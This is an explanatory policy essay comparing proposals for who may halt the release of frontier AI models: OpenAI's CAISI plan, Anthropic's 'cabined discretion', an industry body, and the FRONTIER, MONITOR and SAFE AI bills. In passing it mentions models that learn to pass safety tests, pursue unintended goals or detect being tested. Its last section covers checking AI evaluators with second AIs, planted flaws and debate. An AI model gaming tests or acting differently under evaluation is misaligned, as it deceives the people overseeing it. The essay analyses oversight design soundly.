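METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, and it helps the UK institute and the European AI Office. Governments that want a second opinion on METR's findings may therefore have few other organisations to consult.

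More access and legal power would not remove all the uncertainty. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the November reviews, had warned in September against talking about "auditing" AI companies as though the methods already existed (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on a safety test may only have learned to pass it. An evaluator who reports a finding can explain these doubts, but one with the power to stop a model would have to decide how much evidence is enough.

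## Who should be able to stop an AI model?

METR had no power to stop anything at Anthropic, and the government institutes that test frontier models cannot block a release either. Since June 2026, AI companies and members of Congress have proposed several laws on what should happen after an evaluator reports a danger.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have a government body evaluate each model but let the developer decide whether to release it. Anthropic's framework (2026), published the same month, would let an agency penalise or prohibit releases. Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, prefer an industry-funded body under government supervision. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) works out that design in detail. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would license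 private verifiers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model.

| Proposal | Who assesses the model | Who decides | What triggers the decision | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI | The developer | CAISI finishes its evaluation or misses the deadline | The developer |
| Anthropic, with "cabined discretion" | The developer and an outside evaluator | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | One of four listed violations, such as a finding of significant risk | The courts |
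| Supervised industry body, as Thomas designs it | The body's staff | The body | The model fails the body's tests | The body's board, then a government agency, then the courts |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A licensed private verifier | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary sees an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary or a federal court (the order also expires) |

### A report that the developer must answer

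OpenAI proposes first giving CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money and freer hiring rules. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It would examine what a model can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains, and it could recommend changes. The developer would then decide, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

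This resembles the British rule that ministers must respond publicly to the Climate Change Committee, except that here a company responds. The best argument for it is that evaluators are still learning how to measure these risks. An agency that could block models before it could test them reliably would sometimes block the wrong ones, and might lose the trust it needed later. OpenAI therefore wants to add responsibilities gradually. Publishing CAISI's advice would give it some force in the meantime. A company that ignored a warning would have to defend itself to customers and, if something went wrong, perhaps in court, because OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability. Federal agencies would also refuse to use frontier models without a recognised safety evaluation.

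The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, objects that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models. It counts roughly five frontier companies. If each released four such models a year, CAISI would need to do 20 evaluations. If it could finish only 12 in time, developers could release the other 8 models without one. A government that disliked the requirement could weaken it by cutting CAISI's budget, without asking Congress to repeal it.

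OpenAI also writes that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. Its plan would give elected officials better information for writing them, but companies would still decide whether to release each model, as under the White House accord.

### When the evaluator's finding is the trigger

Anthropic's proposal would require large developers to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish a report on these risks at least every six months. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would read the unredacted report, get access to the most capable models and publish its own view.

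An agency would then look through all this for four kinds of violation:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports, or the outside evaluation is missing.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe, even with their safeguards.

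The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to prevent abuse of these powers. One is to make the agency ask a court for each remedy. Another, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would let the agency act only on the four violations and not on its own assessment of the risk.

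Under cabined discretion, an agency could stop a model only if the company or an outside evaluator had already found it dangerous. This would guard against a government that uses safety as an excuse to punish a company. In June, officials forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market during a quarrel with the company, without publishing any expert finding.

But the rule would also make the evaluator part of the decision. Suppose a developer has met all its procedural duties and rates its own model as safe. The agency could then act only if the evaluator found a significant risk, even if the agency's own scientists were sure that the evaluator was wrong. The evaluator could not ban a model itself, but it could prevent the government from banning one, which is more power than an adviser has. Danish and Norwegian ministers imposed stricter lockdowns than their epidemiologists had recommended, and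 under a rule like this they could not have done so.

Much then depends on how much risk the evaluator counts as "significant". Setting that threshold requires the kind of judgement about how serious errors would be that Rudner thought scientists could not avoid, and here a private organisation would make it. An agency that disagreed could still argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time, so it would have a reason to attack the evaluator's competence when its real objection was to the finding.

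Developers might also choose lenient evaluators, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Suppose there are five evaluators, and each has a 60% chance of finding a significant risk in a doubtful model. A developer who picks one at random has a 40% chance of a favourable finding. A developer who can sound out all five first has a 92% chance that at least one will be favourable (1 − 0.6⁵). Anthropic suggests that the government could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. This would solve much of the problem if there were enough good evaluators, but Anthropic admits that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

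Under this framework, the agency could also act too late. It would work from reports that developers publish on or after release, so people might already be using a dangerous model by the time anyone identified a violation.

### An industry body under supervision

A *self-regulatory organisation* is a private body, funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. Supporters of one for AI point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas proposed an AI version in April. Google adopted the structure in a June plan, and in July Hassabis called for an industry-funded standards body to be running by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar proposal. The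 White House accord of September did not create a self-regulatory organisation.

Thomas argues that such a body could hire people the government cannot. A good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. People from the industry could also write technical rules faster than an agency could. Presidents have been able to dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will since *Trump v. Slaughter*, but they cannot dismiss the directors of a private non-profit. In Thomas's design, only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years.

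Models would have to pass safety tests before anyone used them, even inside the company that built them. The body's staff would also audit how developers train and monitor their models. If a developer contested a finding, the two sides would first try to settle, and a formal ruling would be open to appeal.

Critics expect the companies to control a body they pay for and help to run. Thomas would raise the money through a levy on providers of computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to stop paying. Independent directors would outnumber those from the industry by two or three, much as FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. But a new independent director would need majority support from both the industry directors and the independent ones. Thomas wants this rule so that companies respect the people who judge them. It would also let the companies keep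 out anyone they expected to be strict, which would weaken the main protection against capture.

The body's independence also conflicts with its legal power. American courts do not let a private body's rules take effect unless a government agency approves them, and some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to edit them. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A ban on a company's main AI model could do as much damage as expulsion, so courts might require the supervising agency, whose head the president could dismiss, to review the ban before it took effect.

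The supervisor in Thomas's design would also approve the budget, be able to veto new directors, and write its own rules if the body failed to produce adequate ones. A board outside the president's control could still make findings that the president disliked, but it would have much less independence in enforcing them.

### An order from the Commerce Secretary

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act in the House. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on 23 July. Under the July text, oversight would work like this:

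1. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, licenses private verifiers.
2. Each of the very largest developers hires a verifier, which assesses the company's safeguards at least every six months. The assessment covers models that only the company's own staff use.
3. The verifier reports any weaknesses and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to reply, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the reply is adequate.
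4. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
5. The Secretary may restrict or suspend the model with a provisional order, which lasts for up to 45 days.
6. To keep the restriction longer, the Secretary must publish a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

A catastrophe here is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The developer can ask for a hearing on a provisional order and challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day.

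The verifiers in this design remain advisers, since the Secretary can act without a warning from them or ignore one they give. The Secretary, who makes the decision, answers to an elected president, as Weber would have wanted, and must give reasons for any long suspension.

Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) describes these orders as the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not lawfully have used export controls against Fable 5 for that reason, though it might still have used them by giving a different reason.

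The July text has fewer safeguards against a Secretary who does nothing. It does not require the Secretary to explain why a verifier's warning led to no order. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of the regular assessments, but not of the urgent reports that verifiers must send when a danger emerges between them. State attorneys general could ask to receive both, so officials outside the president's control would at least know of the danger. If a risk is serious but not imminent, the developer has to answer the verifier's recommendations, but the text sets no penalty for rejecting them. (The department could later make some corrections compulsory by regulation.)

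A hostile Secretary could also do damage before a court intervened, because during the first weeks of a provisional order judges could review it only on constitutional grounds.

The verifiers would have mixed incentives. They could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless they had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This encourages them to give warnings. But the developer chooses which verifier to hire, which encourages verifiers to be lenient.

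CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had endorsed the bill by mid-September. OpenAI's own blueprint, however, had left every release decision to the developer.

### The December bills

Other proposals would give different officials the power to stop a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers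 were taking reasonable care.

By early December, members of Congress had written stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still relies on private verifiers, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
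- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before anyone used them, even internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

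The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. That would turn CAISI from an adviser into a decision-maker. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but point out that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once, before most of the new evaluation system was in place to inform their use.

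None of these bills has become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A 2% chance of catastrophe

These designs could treat the same finding differently. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a new model has a catastrophic flaw at 2%. If the flaw is there, releasing the model will cause $50 billion of damage. The developer could find and remove any such flaw in three months, but the delay would cost society $400 million in lost benefits. Releasing the model now has an expected cost of 0.02 × $50 billion, or $1 billion, so it is better to wait. If the damage would be only $10 billion, the expected cost is $200 million, and it is better to release the model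 now. The two choices are equally good when the damage is $20 billion.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would report the 2% and recommend the three-month fix, and the developer would choose. But the developer's costs differ from society's. Suppose that releasing the model early would earn the company $200 million, and that it expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage. Its expected loss is 0.02 × $5 billion, or $100 million, so it expects to gain $100 million by going ahead. Publishing the warning would change this only if the bad publicity cost the company more than that gain.

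Under cabined discretion, the agency can seek a ban if the evaluator calls the 2% significant. If the evaluator calls it low and the developer agrees, the agency has to allow the release, even if it would have set the limit at 1%.

An industry body could have settled the question by setting a limit before anyone tested the model. The model would fail if the limit were 1% and pass if it were 5%. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines on cancer risk have a similar advantage, because they settle some questions in advance.

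Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a private firm acting as verifier would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The firm would therefore do a good deal of what regulators call risk management, since it would have to decide how to weigh benefits against lives. The test also compares the model's total benefits with its risk, when it should compare the cost of a delay with the damage the delay would avoid. If the model had lifetime benefits of $5 billion and expected damage of $1 billion, it would pass, even though a three-month delay would avoid $1 billion of expected damage at a cost of $400 million. The Secretary could step in only by treating the 2% risk as an imminent catastrophic one.

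Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to wait for approval before releasing the model, even if the evaluators ran out of time. OpenAI's plan differs most in that case, because it would let the developer go ahead with the release.

All of this assumes that the chance of a flaw is 2%. With $50 billion at stake, waiting is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.8%. If competent evaluators using different methods could report anything from 0.5% to 8%, whether the model is released might depend on the choice of method.

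### Weak tests and political control

Central banks do best with a measurable goal and fairly quick feedback, and AI evaluators have neither. This is a strong argument against a law that automatically stops a model when it gets a certain score. Such a law could also make the tests less informative, because developers would have more reason to train models to pass them. The lack of a measurable goal and quick feedback is a weaker argument against giving anyone the power to stop a model, because somebody has to choose between releasing it and waiting, however poor the tests are. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter system and revisit it as models and evaluators improve. An expiry date in the first law would force them to revisit it.

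The best reason for letting someone outside the company stop a model is that releasing a dangerous model is harder to undo than holding back a safe one. A developer can release a safe model a few months late, but nobody can get back a dangerous model once a company has published it for anyone to download. This is a better argument for short suspensions that officials must keep justifying, like the FRONTIER Act's expiring orders, than for permanent bans. But delay does harm too, as critics of the action against Fable 5 pointed out, and a regulator who gets the blame for disasters but not for delays will probably hold back too many models.

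Officials gain little from the power to stop a model if they cannot tell when to use it. Like the uninformed official in Aghion and Tirole's model, they would probably approve whatever a better-informed party recommended. AI companies know far more about their models than anyone else. Even the outside evaluator in Anthropic's framework would begin with the developer's risk report.

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would probably learn the most, because they would work inside the companies. But they might come to see things as the companies do, as critics have said of American bank supervisors stationed at the largest banks. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five companies to cover, the government could run the assessments itself, faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The government would still have to match private salaries,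 which is Thomas's main reason for preferring an industry body.

Even after *Slaughter*, Congress can protect experts who report to it, so it could make the finding that a model is dangerous independent of the president, though probably not the decision to stop the model. The proposals do not take full advantage of this. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which would also license the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. A president who wanted a particular model released could appoint a compliant head of CAISI, much as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced the vaccine advisers, and the public might never hear of the danger. This would be harder if evaluators also had to send their findings directly to Congress.

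### AI systems as evaluators

Good evaluators are scarce and companies release models quickly, so regulators may want AI systems to do some of the evaluating. OpenAI wants the government to help build a network of independent assessors, "including by using AI itself". An AI system could run tests, search a company's records or draft a report while people made every decision. A law could go further and let an AI system's finding trigger a ban, or let the system shut down another model without human approval.

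American administrative law has no settled rules for this, but some existing rules suggest limits. In 2004 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency may ask outsiders for advice but, unless Congress has authorised it, may not hand its decisions to them or simply approve whatever they recommend. The same reasoning would probably apply to an official who approved all the recommendations of a company's AI model without examining them.

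People also need a way to challenge the evidence against them. Houston's school district judged its teachers partly by scores from a private company's secret formula. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' lawsuit go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. A developer could make a similar complaint if an AI evaluator rejected its model and nobody could explain why.

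Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and David Lehr were more optimistic in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They argued that agencies could lawfully use machine learning for many decisions, partly because a person has to specify the algorithm's goal precisely. That reason is less reassuring for current models, which take instructions in ordinary language and may have learned to pursue a goal other than the one they were given. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is cautious but would still allow a good deal of automation. A responsible person at the verifier must sign each assessment and certify its accuracy, and only the Secretary can issue an order.

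The power to take authority back from an AI system is a safeguard only if officials can tell when the system is doing badly. Blinder defended the Federal Reserve's authority on the grounds that Congress can take it back. His defence works because inflation figures are public and easy to understand, so Congress can tell when the bank is doing badly. Officials who cannot judge an AI evaluator's work will not know when to take its authority away.

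Suppose an AI evaluator makes a serious mistake in 10% of its evaluations, and officials review every evaluation. If they notice half of the mistakes, they have a 64% chance of catching at least one in the first 20 evaluations. If they notice only 5% of the mistakes, the chance is under 10%. They would then probably conclude that the evaluator had a perfect record, and might give it more authority.

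Officials could have a second AI system check the first. If each misses a tenth of dangerous flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only one in a hundred of them. But if developers trained the two systems in similar ways, they may miss the same flaws, and the second check would add little. Officials could also plant flaws in a model to see whether the evaluator finds them. This is a good test for dangers somebody has already thought of, provided the evaluator cannot tell it is being tested.

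In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed something similar to Pamuk's science court. Two AI systems would argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, who would need less knowledge to judge the argument than to answer the question alone. Akbir Khan and colleagues tried a version in 2024 with questions about stories that the AI debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one.

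This is encouraging, but the judges had help that a regulator might lack. A program checked the debaters' quotations against the story, so the judges knew which ones were genuine. Officials judging a debate about a dangerous model would also need some evidence that did not come from either AI system.

Taking authority back also requires people who can do the work instead. A regulator that had dismissed its human evaluators could still switch off a failing AI evaluator, but it would then have to halt every release or let models through unexamined. It could avoid this by keeping enough specialists to repeat a sample of the evaluations themselves. They would also be the most likely to notice that the AI evaluator was failing.
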